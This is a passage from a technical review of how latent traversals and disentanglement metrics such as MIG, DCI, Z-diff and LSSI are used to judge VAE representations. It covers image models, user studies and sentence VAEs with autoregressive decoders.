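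This arbitrariness is sometimes harmless. If two variables together set the horizontal and vertical position of a square, rotating them gives two diagonal movements, and each row still shows only a change of position. But single-coordinate traversals can also miss a property. For example, a decoder might draw an outline around the square only when $z_3$ and $z_4$ are both above 1. Starting from the all-zeros base point, changing either variable alone never produces an outline, so the images in each row all look the same.

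### Factors that vary together

The datasets in most of these experiments contain every combination of factors equally often, but real data seldom do. Suppose that large squares usually appear on the right, so that size and position have a correlation of 0.8. A disentangled decoder with independent variables would draw large squares on the left as often as on the right, so its output would not match the data. If size and position are jointly normal and each is measured in standard deviations, their sum and difference are independent. A model that uses the sum and difference as its variables can match the data exactly, but traversing the sum makes the square grow and move right at the same time.

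Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove that if the prior treats the latent variables as independent but the true factors are correlated, a model can match the data distribution only if its representation is entangled. The training objective therefore favors entangled representations, whereas in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues it favored neither entangled nor disentangled ones.

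They trained 4,260 models to see what happens in practice. In one dataset of rendered rooms, they made the object's size correlate strongly with the viewing angle. Even the best-scoring of the 180 models trained on this data had two variables that each changed both properties. One followed the main line of the correlation, and the other made a smaller change across it. Across the 180 models, a measure of entanglement averaged 0.38 for the correlated pair, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. The average for the same pair was 0.13 with a weak correlation and 0.08 with none. The usual overall scores did not reveal the problem because they average over all the factors.

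Träuble and colleagues reduced the figure from 0.38 to 0.17 by using 100 labelled images to fit a linear correction to the two mixed variables. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave perfect scores. But labels don't remove the conflict with independence. If one group of variables determines size, another determines position, and the groups are independent, then size and position must be independent too. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) makes this point for fully supervised training and proposes a weaker requirement, independence conditional on the factors.

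Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that factors may be correlated as long as every combination can occur. They give the example of a ball's position on a field, described either by two Cartesian coordinates or by distance and angle from the centre. On a rectangular field, every pair of Cartesian coordinates is possible, but a distance long enough to reach a corner would put the ball off the field at other angles, so only the Cartesian description meets the condition. In tests on synthetic data, their models recovered correlated factors about as well as independent ones. This is compatible with the results of Träuble and colleagues, whose VAEs had a fixed prior with independent variables, because the models of Simon and colleagues learned a prior that allowed dependence and their training penalised departures from orthogonality.

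### From one neighbourhood to the whole space

Readers tend to extend what they see in a few rows to the rest of the latent space. Matthes and colleagues prove that a decoder that is disentangled near every point is also disentangled globally, under certain conditions on the factors and the decoder. One condition is that when any single factor is held fixed, continuous paths must connect all the remaining combinations of factors.

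To see why, suppose that small squares occur at every position but large ones only at the far left and far right. A large square then can't move from one side to the other without changing size. A latent variable could control size alone on both sides but use different scales, so that a value of 1 means size 12 on the left and size 14 on the right. Traversals from either side would look clean despite the mismatch. The theorem also requires each factor to vary continuously, which excludes discrete factors such as shape (heart, oval or square).

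It also assumes disentanglement near every point, which a few rows can't establish, as the decoder with the extra term $3z_1z_2$ showed.

Some encouraging evidence suggests that decoders behave consistently beyond the training data. Träuble and colleagues used their model of correlated rooms to encode combinations of size and angle that had almost no chance of occurring in training. The model reconstructed them, and traversals from these new base points changed the other factors as expected, though size and angle remained entangled.

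### The properties a person would name

Even if only one set of factors is independent, it may not be the set that people have words for. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) illustrates this with the sum and difference of two normal variables of equal variance, which are as independent as the originals. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) observes that much earlier work aimed to recover the "true" factors. That notion is clear for synthetic images, because a program generated them from a list of factors. Real data probably have many more factors than a model has latent variables. The model must then combine several factors in one variable or leave some out, and a strict reader will find fault with any traversal row that shows a combination.

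The right description also depends on its use. Cartesian coordinates suit a groundskeeper who wants to know which part of the field is worn. Someone studying shots would prefer the distance and angle to the goal, both of which change in a traversal of either Cartesian coordinate.

### What a failed and a passed traversal license

When several properties change along a row, the researcher can conclude that this coordinate does not control one of them alone from this base point. The model may still have separated them. With some labelled images, the researcher can look for better directions, as Saha and colleagues did, and repeat the traversal along those. If a new direction changes only the size, the model had separated size, but the axes were misaligned. If no straight direction works, the properties may still be separable along a curve. With the extra term $3z_1z_2$, for example, changing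 the size at a fixed position requires a curved path from most base points.

A clean row is direct evidence only that, over this range and from this base point, the coordinate changes one property and leaves alone the others that the reader checked. To extend the claim to the whole model, a researcher needs to try more base points and examine the remaining variables. Crediting the training method also requires traversals from several runs, without picking the best, because the random seed accounted for about two-fifths of the variance in Locatello and colleagues' scores. Preferably, the strongest variations in the data should not already coincide with the factors.

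## Judging the decoded outputs by eye and by score

In most papers, a researcher who trained the model judges whether a row shows one property changing. Two studies showed traversals to outsiders instead, and several papers replace the viewer with a formula. Some formulas score the decoded outputs, but the best-known ones score the encoder, and their scores can conflict with the results of a traversal of the same model.

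### Guessing a value and rebuilding a target

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, wanted a task that people do well with an interpretable model and badly with an uninterpretable one. To test candidate tasks, they needed models whose quality they knew beforehand. On the shapes dataset they used three, each with five latent variables. The "true model" is a decoder that they trained on the actual values of shape, rotation, size and position, so each variable sets exactly one factor. A plain autoencoder, which has no KL penalty, mixed the factors heavily. A VAE came out between the two. They also built three such models for a dataset of curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave:

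$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5).$$

Here the factors are slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase.

In the guessing task, participants saw one output and had to say whether a particular variable was low, medium or high. Some could consult traversals, shown as five rows, each built from a random base point by moving the variable through seven values. Others could consult exemplars, which were eight outputs for each level, with the other variables free to differ. Everyone could ask for more examples and learned after each answer whether it was right.

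In the rebuilding task, which Ross and colleagues call interactive reconstruction, the participant saw a starting output, a target output and a slider for every variable. Moving a slider changed the output immediately, and a percentage showed how closely it matched the target. To solve a question, the participant had to reach 90 per cent, but could skip it after 30 seconds.

They recruited 15 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each combination of task and dataset, 90 in all, and each person worked with all three models. The table gives the share of correct guesses or of rebuilt targets. Random guessing would score 0.33.

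| Task | Dataset | Plain autoencoder | VAE | True model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, with traversals | shapes | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Guess, with exemplars | shapes | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Guess, with exemplars | curves | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Rebuild the target | shapes | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Rebuild the target | curves | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The guessing task didn't clearly separate the models. With traversals of the shapes, people did about as well on the tangled autoencoder as on the true model, and with exemplars of the curves they did best on the autoencoder. None of the differences in guessing was significant under the study's threshold, which was very strict because Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests. On the rebuilding task, results for the autoencoder and the true model differed significantly on both datasets.

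This is partly because people could guess without understanding anything. In a pilot with three students who thought aloud, one described comparing pictures until something matched, and another described "blind trust" in visual matching. Matching was sometimes easy with the autoencoder because its outputs at the low end of a variable all looked alike, as did those at the high end, which can happen even when the variable has no meaning that anyone could name.

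Some of the true model's factors were easy to understand but hard to guess. A rotation close to 0 and one close to a full turn give nearly the same picture, yet one counts as low and the other as high, and phase has the same problem. Accuracy fell almost to chance for these factors, while it was close to perfect for shape and size. On the curves, frequency is almost invisible when the amplitude is small, because a nearly flat wave looks like a straight line at any frequency. This problem comes from the choice of base point, and it affects even a perfectly disentangled model.

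The layout also affected how well people did. They struggled with traversals of horizontal position, where the shape moves in the same direction as the row, but made almost no mistakes on vertical position. With exemplars, the two were about equally hard. A printed row already uses horizontal space to show the order of the steps, which makes horizontal movement harder to see. An animation, or a column instead of a row, would avoid this.

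Participants in this experiment had to place a new picture on a scale, whereas a researcher reading a figure asks what changes along the row and whether anything else does. A rotation row that left participants guessing at random would look excellent in a paper. So the results don't show that researchers misread their traversals, only that a person can use a traversal successfully when the variable is entangled and fail when it is not.

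In a smaller part of the study, which is closer to the researcher's situation, ten students rebuilt handwritten digits and typed a label beside any slider they thought they understood. Five of them used models with five continuous variables. Each variable of the plain autoencoder got at most one label. One β-TCVAE had an extra variable tied to the digit's identity during training, and all five students labelled the same one of its continuous variables as some kind of rotation or skew. For the β-TCVAE without the extra variable, the labels often named digits ("6-7", "3-5-6") rather than a property of the handwriting. A comparison of independent labels like this would be easy to add to a published traversal.

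Rebuilding also has weaknesses. It depends on every variable at once, so a good result doesn't identify which variables are disentangled. People who had given up on understanding the sliders could still adjust them one at a time until the agreement percentage peaked. Ross and colleagues consider whether this explains their results, since a model that can produce fewer different images leaves less to search through. They reject this explanation because people did best with the true model for the curves, which has a larger range than the other models because it can reproduce every curve exactly.

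### Traversals as previews

Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022), in *GANSlider*, studied the same kind of task with 138 participants and realistic faces. They removed the agreement percentage because some of Ross's participants had relied on it and ignored the sliders. Their sliders controlled StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, along the main directions of variation in its latent space. They found these directions by principal component analysis, which does not guarantee that they are disentangled.

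Each participant used ordinary sliders in half the tasks and "filmstrip" sliders in the other half. A filmstrip slider has five small faces along its track, generated at points between −5 and 5. The strip is a traversal from the current face, so whenever the participant moved one slider, the system redrew the strips on all the others from the new base point. The number of sliders rose from one to ten during each half.

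With ordinary sliders, people tended to start at the top and try each in turn, and at first they moved away from the target, apparently to find out what the sliders did. With strips, they chose sliders in a less fixed order and didn't move away from the target at the start. By the study's estimates, the strips cut actions by 17 per cent and overshoots of the target by 28 per cent. But Dang and colleagues found no significant improvement in speed, in the likeness of the final face, or in how well people felt they could interpret the sliders. More people preferred the strips than the plain sliders, though one found the extra pictures distracting.

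The number of variables had a much clearer effect. Each additional slider raised the number of actions by about 19 per cent and cut the odds of a better interpretability rating by about a third. Dang and colleagues recommend showing users at most three to five sliders. Reading a printed grid takes less effort than using live sliders, but ten rows is already a lot to compare by eye.

### A matrix of variances

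The variance score that Lang and colleagues average over many base points has the name Feature Variance Heterogeneity via Latent Traversal (FVH-LT). It needs no labels, and a program computes it in five steps:

1. Train the model several times from different random starts.
2. In each trained model, encode an example and traverse one latent variable from it.
3. Decode every step and compute the variance of each output feature along the row. In a table of data a feature is a column, and in an image it is a pixel.
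4. Repeat for every variable and every example, and average the variances over the examples.
5. Match up the variables of the different training runs and average again.

The result is a matrix with an entry for each pair of latent variable and output feature. A large entry means the feature changes a lot when the variable moves.

The simple decoder from earlier had size $10 + 2z_1$ and position $20 + 5z_2$. Traversing $z_1$ over the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which have a sample variance of 2.5, gives size a variance of $2^2 \times 2.5 = 10$. The table also includes the rotated version of this decoder and the version with $3z_1z_2$ added to its position, with variances averaged over base points from a standard normal prior.

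| Decoder | Variable | Variance of size | Variance of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $z_1$ | 10 | 0 |
| Original | $z_2$ | 0 | 62.5 |
| Rotated | $u_1$ | 5 | 31.25 |
| Rotated | $u_2$ | 5 | 31.25 |
| With $3z_1z_2$ | $z_1$ | 10 | 22.5 |
| With $3z_1z_2$ | $z_2$ | 0 | 85 |

In the original decoder, each variable has one non-zero entry. In the last decoder, $z_1$ has an entry of 22.5 for position, but it would have been 0 if the traversal had started only from the all-zeros base point. The entries are variances, which can't be negative, so rightward and leftward movements from different base points don't cancel in the average.

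These numbers are closely related to the decoder's Jacobian, the table of its partial derivatives. Write $g_j$ for the decoder's output on feature $j$ and $\delta$ for the distance moved along variable $k$. For small movements,

$$g_j(z_k + \delta) \approx g_j(z_k) + \delta\,\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial z_k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{Var}(g_j) \approx \Big(\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial z_k}\Big)^2 \mathrm{Var}(\delta).$$

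If every variable moves through equally spread steps, each entry is approximately proportional to the squared sensitivity of the feature to the variable. This approximation can fail over a long range. For example, a feature that rises equally on both sides of the base point has a derivative of zero there but a large variance. Squaring also discards the sign, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ have identical rows in the table although one moves the growing square to the right and the other moves it to the left.

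The matching in step 5 is necessary because the order of the variables is arbitrary, so the first variable in one run may correspond to the third in another. Lang and colleagues separate informative from uninformative variables by their KL penalties, take the run with the most informative variables as a reference, and pair variables whose rows in the matrix correlate most strongly, then pair any leftovers at random. If different runs have learned different variables, the averaged matrix will blur them together, so the separate matrices are worth checking too.

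### A single number for the matrix

To compare models, Lang and colleagues reduce the matrix to a latent space separation index (LSSI) between 0 and 1. With $A_{ki}$ for the entry of variable $k$ and feature $i$,

$$\mathrm{LSSI} = c_1\,c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i |A_{ki} - A_{ji}|}{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i (A_{ki} + A_{ji})}.$$

The fraction compares every pair of variables. It equals 1 if no two variables affect the same feature and 0 if all of them affect the features identically. The factor $c_1$ is the share of features that at least one variable affects strongly. The factor $c_2$ is small when most of the variance belongs to one or two variables, so a model can't score well by using a single variable for everything.

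The index is 0 for the rotated decoder. It should be 1 for the original, and the fraction is 1, but position varies so much more than size that $z_2$ accounts for 86 per cent of the total variance. This makes both $c_2$ and the index about 0.31. Dividing size and position by their standard deviations first raises the index to 1. Lang and colleagues standardise their data "as needed", and that choice affects this index.

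They tested the method on seven datasets. In two synthetic tables, built from four and six known factors, the matrix for their combined model recovered the right number of informative variables and matched them to the right columns. In a table of white wines, one variable affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, three measures that a chemist would recognise as a single property. The method is slow on large images. For the celebrity faces, each run on 1,000 images took about an hour, while training the model took four minutes.

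The evidence that the index measures disentanglement comes from the synthetic tables, where Lang and colleagues could also compute two older scores that require known factors. On the larger table, all three measures ranked β-VAE last, with an index of 0.25 against 0.87 or more for the other five models. On the smaller table, the agreement is looser than the "consistent monotonic relationship" they report. β-VAE again had the lowest index, 0.37, but it got 0.90 on the older score of Higgins and colleagues, higher than the 0.84 of a model with an index of 0.63.

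The index is also harder to interpret for images. If one variable moves a shape horizontally and another moves it vertically, a reader would call them perfectly disentangled, but both change many of the same pixels, so their rows in the matrix overlap. This is probably one reason the best index was only 0.18 on handwritten digits and 0.12 on faces, when the same model reached 0.89 and 0.91 on the synthetic tables. A low value on images is therefore weak evidence of entanglement. The matrix is more informative for a table of wines, where each feature already has a name.

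### Scores that treat the row as an image

Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, base a score on the idea that a disentangled variable is easy to recognise by its effect. They draw 10,000 pairs of latent vectors, each pair differing in one randomly chosen variable, decode both vectors and subtract one image from the other. They then train a classifier to identify the variable from the difference image, using only 1 per cent of the pairs for simple datasets and 10 per cent for faces and chairs. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining pairs, averaged over three repetitions.

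The training set must be small, because with enough examples a classifier could learn even a complicated effect. But a simple effect can still mix factors. In the rotated decoder, $u_1$ always makes the square grow as it moves right, and $u_2$ always makes it grow as it moves left. A classifier might well learn these regular patterns from a hundred pairs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that entangled variables can produce stable patterns, and rely on such patterns being hard to spot in a few images.

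A year later, the same researchers proposed a score that responds directly to rotation. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) measure how much the image changes along a traversal. They move a variable from −4 to 4 in small steps and compute the perceptual distance between neighbouring images, which is the difference between the responses they produce in a network trained to recognise objects. They add up the distances along the row, average over base points, and sum over all variables with a noticeable effect, so a lower total is better.

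In the demonstration, one variable sets the colour of a room's wall and another the colour of its floor. As the two axes rotate, the total distance reaches its minima exactly where each axis changes one colour. The square behaves similarly if distance is the ordinary straight-line distance in size and position. Unit steps along the two original variables cover a total of 2 + 5 = 7, and unit steps along the two rotated ones cover $2\sqrt{14.5} \approx 7.6$. With equal coefficients of 2 and 2, however, the total would be 4 both before and after rotation. With this simple measure of distance, the score therefore can't distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones when the coefficients are equal, and neither can VAE training.

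The score agrees fairly well with scores based on known factors if the comparison excludes models that have learned too little. Across 1,800 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on the shapes, its rank correlations with four such scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Among models with at least five active variables, they ranged from 0.45 to 0.72. A model that encodes only two factors, each along its own axis, has short traversals and scores very well, because the score doesn't penalise missing factors. The score also depends on which changes the recognition network is sensitive to. On faces, the variable for colour saturation got a very low distance, although the change is easy to see.

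### Scores that use the encoder and known factors

The most widely used scores measure how the encoder's codes depend on the factors of a dataset. They require those factors to be known, but they don't involve decoding. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of autoencoders for text, still lists several of these scores as the common choices.

**Z-diff**, which Higgins and colleagues introduced with β-VAE, uses pairs of examples that share the value of a chosen factor but differ at random in everything else. It averages the absolute difference between the two examples' codes over many pairs. If one variable encodes only the chosen factor, its average difference is zero. A linear classifier predicts the factor from the averaged differences, and its accuracy is the score.

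**Z-min-var**, by Kim and Mnih, also fixes a factor and encodes a batch of examples. It divides each variable's codes by that variable's standard deviation over the whole dataset, then finds the variable that varies least in the batch. A majority vote links each variable to the factor that was most often fixed when that variable varied least. The score is how accurately these links predict the fixed factor in new batches.

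**The mutual information gap (MIG)** comes from the inventors of β-TCVAE, in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. As *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) explains, it is zero only if the two are independent and greatest if each determines the other. For every factor $v_k$, MIG takes the variable $z_{j_k}$ with the most information about it and subtracts the information held by the runner-up:

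$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j_k} I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

Dividing by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The original MIG used codes sampled from the encoder's distribution. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the encoder's means instead and sorts each variable's values into 20 bins, so two papers may report different MIGs for the same model.

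**DCI**, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The method trains a predictor of each factor from all the latent variables and records how important each variable is to each prediction. A variable's disentanglement is $1 - H_K(P)$, where $P$ is the distribution of its importance over the $K$ factors and $H_K$ is the entropy with logarithms to base $K$. A variable that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score is a weighted average over the variables. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's distribution of importance over the variables, to measure how far the factor depends on a single variable. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

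### Two ideal codes with different scores

Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, show how much these definitions differ. They imagined strings of four symbols, A, B, C and D, each with 20 possible values, as in "A9 B17 C13 D3". The four choices are the factors. Zhang and colleagues then wrote down two ideal codes by hand, without training an encoder. One gives each factor a single variable, and the other gives each factor two variables of its own. No variable in either code depends on more than one factor. They computed six scores, as percentages:

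| Score | One variable per factor | Two variables per factor |
|---|---|---|
| Z-diff | 100 | 100 |
| Z-min-var | 100 | 100 |
| Modularity | 100 | 100 |
| MIG | 81.05 | 5.73 |
| DCI disentanglement | 66.47 | 63.45 |
| SAP | 4.68 | 3.98 |

Modularity measures whether each variable has information about only one factor. SAP resembles MIG but replaces mutual information with the accuracy of a classifier that takes one variable as input.

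MIG falls close to zero for the code with two variables per factor, because the second most informative variable carries almost as much information about the factor as the first. A traversal could still pass on every row, as with other duplicated variables. Unlike MIG, Z-diff doesn't penalize the duplication.

No code could be better than the first one, so its imperfect scores need another explanation. The MIG shortfall is probably due to binning. Zhang and colleagues chose the 20 numbers for each factor at random between −1 and 1, and 20 random numbers seldom fall into 20 different bins. When two share a bin, the code appears not to distinguish them. The expected loss is about 18 per cent, nearly the whole shortfall. For DCI, the random forest that makes the predictions must have assigned some importance to irrelevant variables. Readers therefore can't assume that a published MIG of 0.81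 or DCI of 0.66 falls short of 1 because of entanglement.

(Anyone reimplementing Z-min-var from this paper should note that it describes choosing the variable with the largest variance. Lang and colleagues give the smallest, which is the rule that makes sense. With the largest, the ideal code could not have scored 100.)

### Why these scores and a traversal can disagree

The encoder's scores would stay the same if someone replaced the decoder with a broken one. That is an obvious way for the two kinds of test to part company, but they can disagree even when the decoder exactly reverses the encoder. Keep the simple decoder's size at $10 + 2z_1$ and let

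$$\text{position} = 20 + 5z_2 + 3z_1.$$

Traversing $z_1$ changes both size and position, and traversing $z_2$ changes only position. The encoder that reverses this decoder is

$$z_1 = \frac{\text{size} - 10}{2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\text{position} - 20}{5} - 0.3\,(\text{size} - 10).$$

Now $z_1$ depends on size alone, and $z_2$ depends on both factors. The encoder therefore mixes the factors in $z_2$, but in a traversal it is varying $z_1$ that changes both.

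Suppose that size and position vary independently in the data. Pairs of squares with the same size always have the same $z_1$, and pairs with the same position don't, so the Z-diff classifier makes no mistakes. Z-min-var is also perfect, because $z_1$ varies least when size is fixed and $z_2$ varies least when position is fixed. Yet traversing $z_1$ makes the square slide as it grows. MIG is somewhat lower because $z_2$ holds some information about size. DCI uses predictors that map codes to factors, the same direction as a decoder, and it shows the problem in $z_1$, as the traversal does. Predicting position requires both variables, so $z_1$ matters for two factors.

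MIG can also be high when disentanglement fails completely. Suppose a dataset has three sizes and three positions, one latent variable takes a different value for each of the nine combinations, and the other variables carry no information about size or position. MIG is then 1, because that one variable determines both properties. Yet a traversal of it runs through all nine combinations, changing both size and position. *FAVAE* (2019) trained VAEs on sequences and found that with a large β, all the information about simple trajectories gathered in one variable and MIG rose. It had to exclude such models before using the score.

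Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, searched systematically for cases where the scores fail. Like Zhang and colleagues, they constructed codes directly from known factors, so any error had to come from the score itself. DCI's disentanglement part was perfect for codes that had lost nine of ten factors, because the remaining variables each encoded only one factor. When factors were correlated, it was lower even for codes that had recovered every factor. Another common score, which pairs each factor with one variable and averages their correlations, made the opposite error, reaching 0.97 for entangled codes.

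A traversal shares the first of these weaknesses. If the model never learned to represent rotation, no row will show rotation, and every row may still be clean. The simplest way to catch this is to compare the original example with its decoded version, which takes one extra picture per row.

Conversely, decoded images can look correct even when the encoder has a problem. Matthes and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pictures of balls, with a separate group of latent variables for each ball. Because the balls are interchangeable, the encoder has to assign each one to a group, and somewhere along a continuous movement that assignment has to flip. When they moved one ball sideways in the true scene and encoded every frame, the codes jumped, but the reconstructed images matched the truth throughout. The jump hardly matters for generating pictures, but it does matter for using the codes as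 measurements, and it is visible only in the encoder's output.

Lang and colleagues compute the same index from two matrices, the matrix of variances and one they estimate by regressing the encoder's means on the input features. On a table of statistics from the 2018 football World Cup, β-VAE scored higher than their own model with the traversals (0.20 to 0.13) but lower with the regression (0.40 to 0.46). The regression favours sparse answers, which may explain its higher scores overall, but the rankings also differ, and the data contain no known factors that could show which ranking is right.

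## From a latent vector to a sentence

An image decoder outputs numbers, so a small change in a latent variable can make a shape slightly larger or a wall slightly darker. A sentence decoder has to choose words, and no word lies partway between "he" and "they". Most sentence decoders also write one word at a time, and each choice depends on the words before it. Both facts make a traversal harder to interpret.

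### The sentence VAE

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues adapted the VAE to text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2016). They started from the recurrent language model, a network that predicts each word from the previous ones and keeps a running internal state. Such a model generates fluent sentences but has no single vector that represents a whole sentence's topic, style or structure, so they added one.

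Their encoder reads a sentence word by word, but its output has the same form as in an image VAE. The decoder is a second recurrent network, which turns $z$ into text in four steps:

1. A linear layer converts $z$ into the decoder's initial state.
2. From its current state, the decoder computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. (A token here is a word or a punctuation mark.) A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
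3. A decoding rule picks one token.
4. The decoder takes that token as its next input, updates its state and returns to step 2. It stops when it picks the marker for the end of the sentence.

A decoder that feeds its own output back in like this is autoregressive. It gives a sentence $x$ of $T$ tokens the probability

$$p(x|z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z).$$

If "they" has probability 0.88, "were" has probability 0.9 after "they", and "late" has probability 0.5 after "they were", then "they were late" has probability 0.88 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.40, before counting the end marker.

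Early image VAEs computed every pixel from $z$ alone. As Bowman and colleagues point out, this forces the model to store in $z$ whatever the pixels have in common. A sentence decoder also uses the preceding words, which let it predict a great deal, and it can ignore $z$ altogether, a failure called posterior collapse.

The decoder can also receive the latent vector at every step instead of only at the start. Bowman and colleagues tried this and saw little difference in the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues later compared four ways of connecting $z$ to a small recurrent decoder, keeping the KL term nearly constant, and found that the choice affected disentanglement. With $z$ as the initial state only, the model used an average of 1.2 of its 4 variables on one artificial corpus and 2.2 of 8 on another. Supplying $z$ alongside each input word raised these averages to 2.0 and 4.0 and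 generally improved the disentanglement scores.

To see what their latent space encoded, Bowman and colleagues decoded points on a straight line between two latent vectors, $z(t) = (1-t)z_1 + t z_2$. This interpolation, which they call homotopy, usually changes all the coordinates at once. They used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Because this is deterministic, any difference between two outputs must come from $z$.

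With an ordinary autoencoder, a path from a sentence about groceries to one about horses went through "horses are to buy any animal". The VAE, trained on about 80 million sentences from e-books, did much better. Its intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared a topic or structure. On one path, "it was quiet for a moment" led to "it was dark and cold" and then to "there was a pause".

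The space between two codes contains usable sentences, but the meaning doesn't change steadily along the line. One path goes from a quiet moment to darkness and cold, then to a pause. On another, the decoder produces "i can do it" three times, each time followed by a negative sentence, so negation appears and disappears repeatedly along a straight line in the latent space. Bowman and colleagues observe that the codes mostly capture syntax, such as the number of words and their parts of speech, and that sentences with opposite sentiment can have similar codes. These paths can't show whether any single variable controls negation or another property, because all the coordinates change together.

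The same experiments showed that a base point may not decode to the sentence that was encoded. When the researchers encoded "i went to the kitchen" and decoded the mean, they got the sentence back. But "we looked out at the setting sun" came back as "they were laughing at the same time". Random draws from the encoder's distribution for the kitchen sentence produced "i went to my apartment" and "i looked around the room". Using a random draw instead of the mean can therefore change the whole sentence, though the choice probably matters little for images. The right comparison for the rest of the row is the sentence decoded at the base point, not the original.

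### Smooth probabilities and abrupt words

Suppose that a decoder's first word is either "he" or "they", and that one latent variable $z$ affects the choice. With only two candidates, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, of the difference between their scores. Let the probability of "they" be $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4z-2)$ in one decoder and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(0.4z-2)$ in another. Greedy decoding then gives these rows:

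| | $z=-2$ | $z=-1$ | $z=0$ | $z=1$ | $z=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{sigmoid}(4z-2)$ | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| First word | he | he | he | they | they |
| $\mathrm{sigmoid}(0.4z-2)$ | 0.057 | 0.083 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| First word | he | he | he | he | he |

In the first decoder, the step from −2 to −1 multiplies the probability of "they" by more than 50, but the text stays the same. The step from 0.49 to 0.51 barely changes the probability but makes "they" more probable than "he", so the word changes.

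In the second decoder, the probability rises fourfold over the row, but the sentence never changes. It would change only at $z = 5$, far outside the usual range. If these numbers were the brightness of a pixel, a viewer would see it lighten. An unchanging row of sentences is therefore much weaker evidence of an unused variable than an unchanging row of images.

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, make the smoothness of the probabilities an explicit assumption. For every sentence $x$ and any two latent vectors, they require that

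$$|\log p(x|z_1) - \log p(x|z_2)| \leq L\,\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. If the pronoun is the only thing that depends on $z$, both decoders in the table meet this condition, with $L = 4$ and $L = 0.4$. The condition limits how fast the probabilities can change, but it doesn't limit how different the most probable sentence can be on either side of a switch.

In their experiments with small recurrent models, they computed a sentiment direction $v$ by averaging the codes of positive and negative restaurant reviews and taking the difference, then added multiples of $v$ to the code of a new sentence. One autoencoder returned "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy" unchanged at $v$ and $1.5v$, but at $2v$ it wrote "the food is entirely and beef". This direction combines many coordinates, but a single coordinate could produce the same pattern. Across many test sentences, the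 same model changed the sentiment in 7, 25 and 58 per cent of cases at the three distances. The percentage rises steadily because different sentences switch at different points, even if each one changes abruptly.

Abrupt changes can occur without an autoregressive decoder. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, compress four tokens into one vector and decode all four at once, taking the most probable token in each position. When they trained this autoencoder only to reconstruct its input, a small change in the vector could produce unrelated tokens. After they added a KL penalty and other regularisation, the encoder's noise settled at a standard deviation of about 0.3 per variable, and the decoder still recovered more than 99.9 per cent of the tokens. *AURORA-LM* (2026) also reports near-perfect recovery under mild noise, and differences between its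 models appear only under stronger noise.

This stability is useful for generating text, but it can make a traversal uninformative. During training, Shao and colleagues also set a random 15 per cent of the latent variables to zero before decoding, so the decoder had to learn not to depend on any single one. Changing one of the 128 variables might well leave all four tokens unchanged, even though the variables together determine them.

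The encoder can also cause jumps by placing unrelated sentences next to each other. Shen and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently flexible autoencoder whose codes must match a prior, the reconstruction objective does not determine which training sentence goes with which latent point, because some decoder can reconstruct the sentences equally well after they are shuffled among the points. In one of their models, the five nearest neighbours of a sentence praising a waitress included a complaint about a bland crab sandwich.

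To address this, they delete random words from each input and train the model to recover the full sentence. Similar sentences often look alike after the deletions, so the model does better if it gives them similar codes. After this training, a sentence's nearest neighbours in the latent space included about 1.5 to 2 times as many of the sentences closest to it in wording. Arranging the latent space better makes the sentences on either side of a switch more alike, but it does not remove the switch.

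### How one early word changes the rest

Return to the first he/they decoder and suppose that $z$ has no effect after the first word. After "he" the decoder prefers "was", and after "they" it prefers "were". Suppose also that "tired" is the most probable word after "he was", while "married" is the most probable after "they were", simply because those phrases were common in the training text. The greedy row is then

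| $z$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | he was tired | he was tired | he was tired | they were married | they were married |

The variable directly influences only the pronoun, which then influences the rest of the sentence. A reader would wrongly conclude that the variable mixes grammatical number with subject matter. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can force the decoder to begin with "they were" at both ends of the row and compare the next-word probabilities. In this example, the probabilities are identical. If they differed, $z$ would also be influencing the later words directly.

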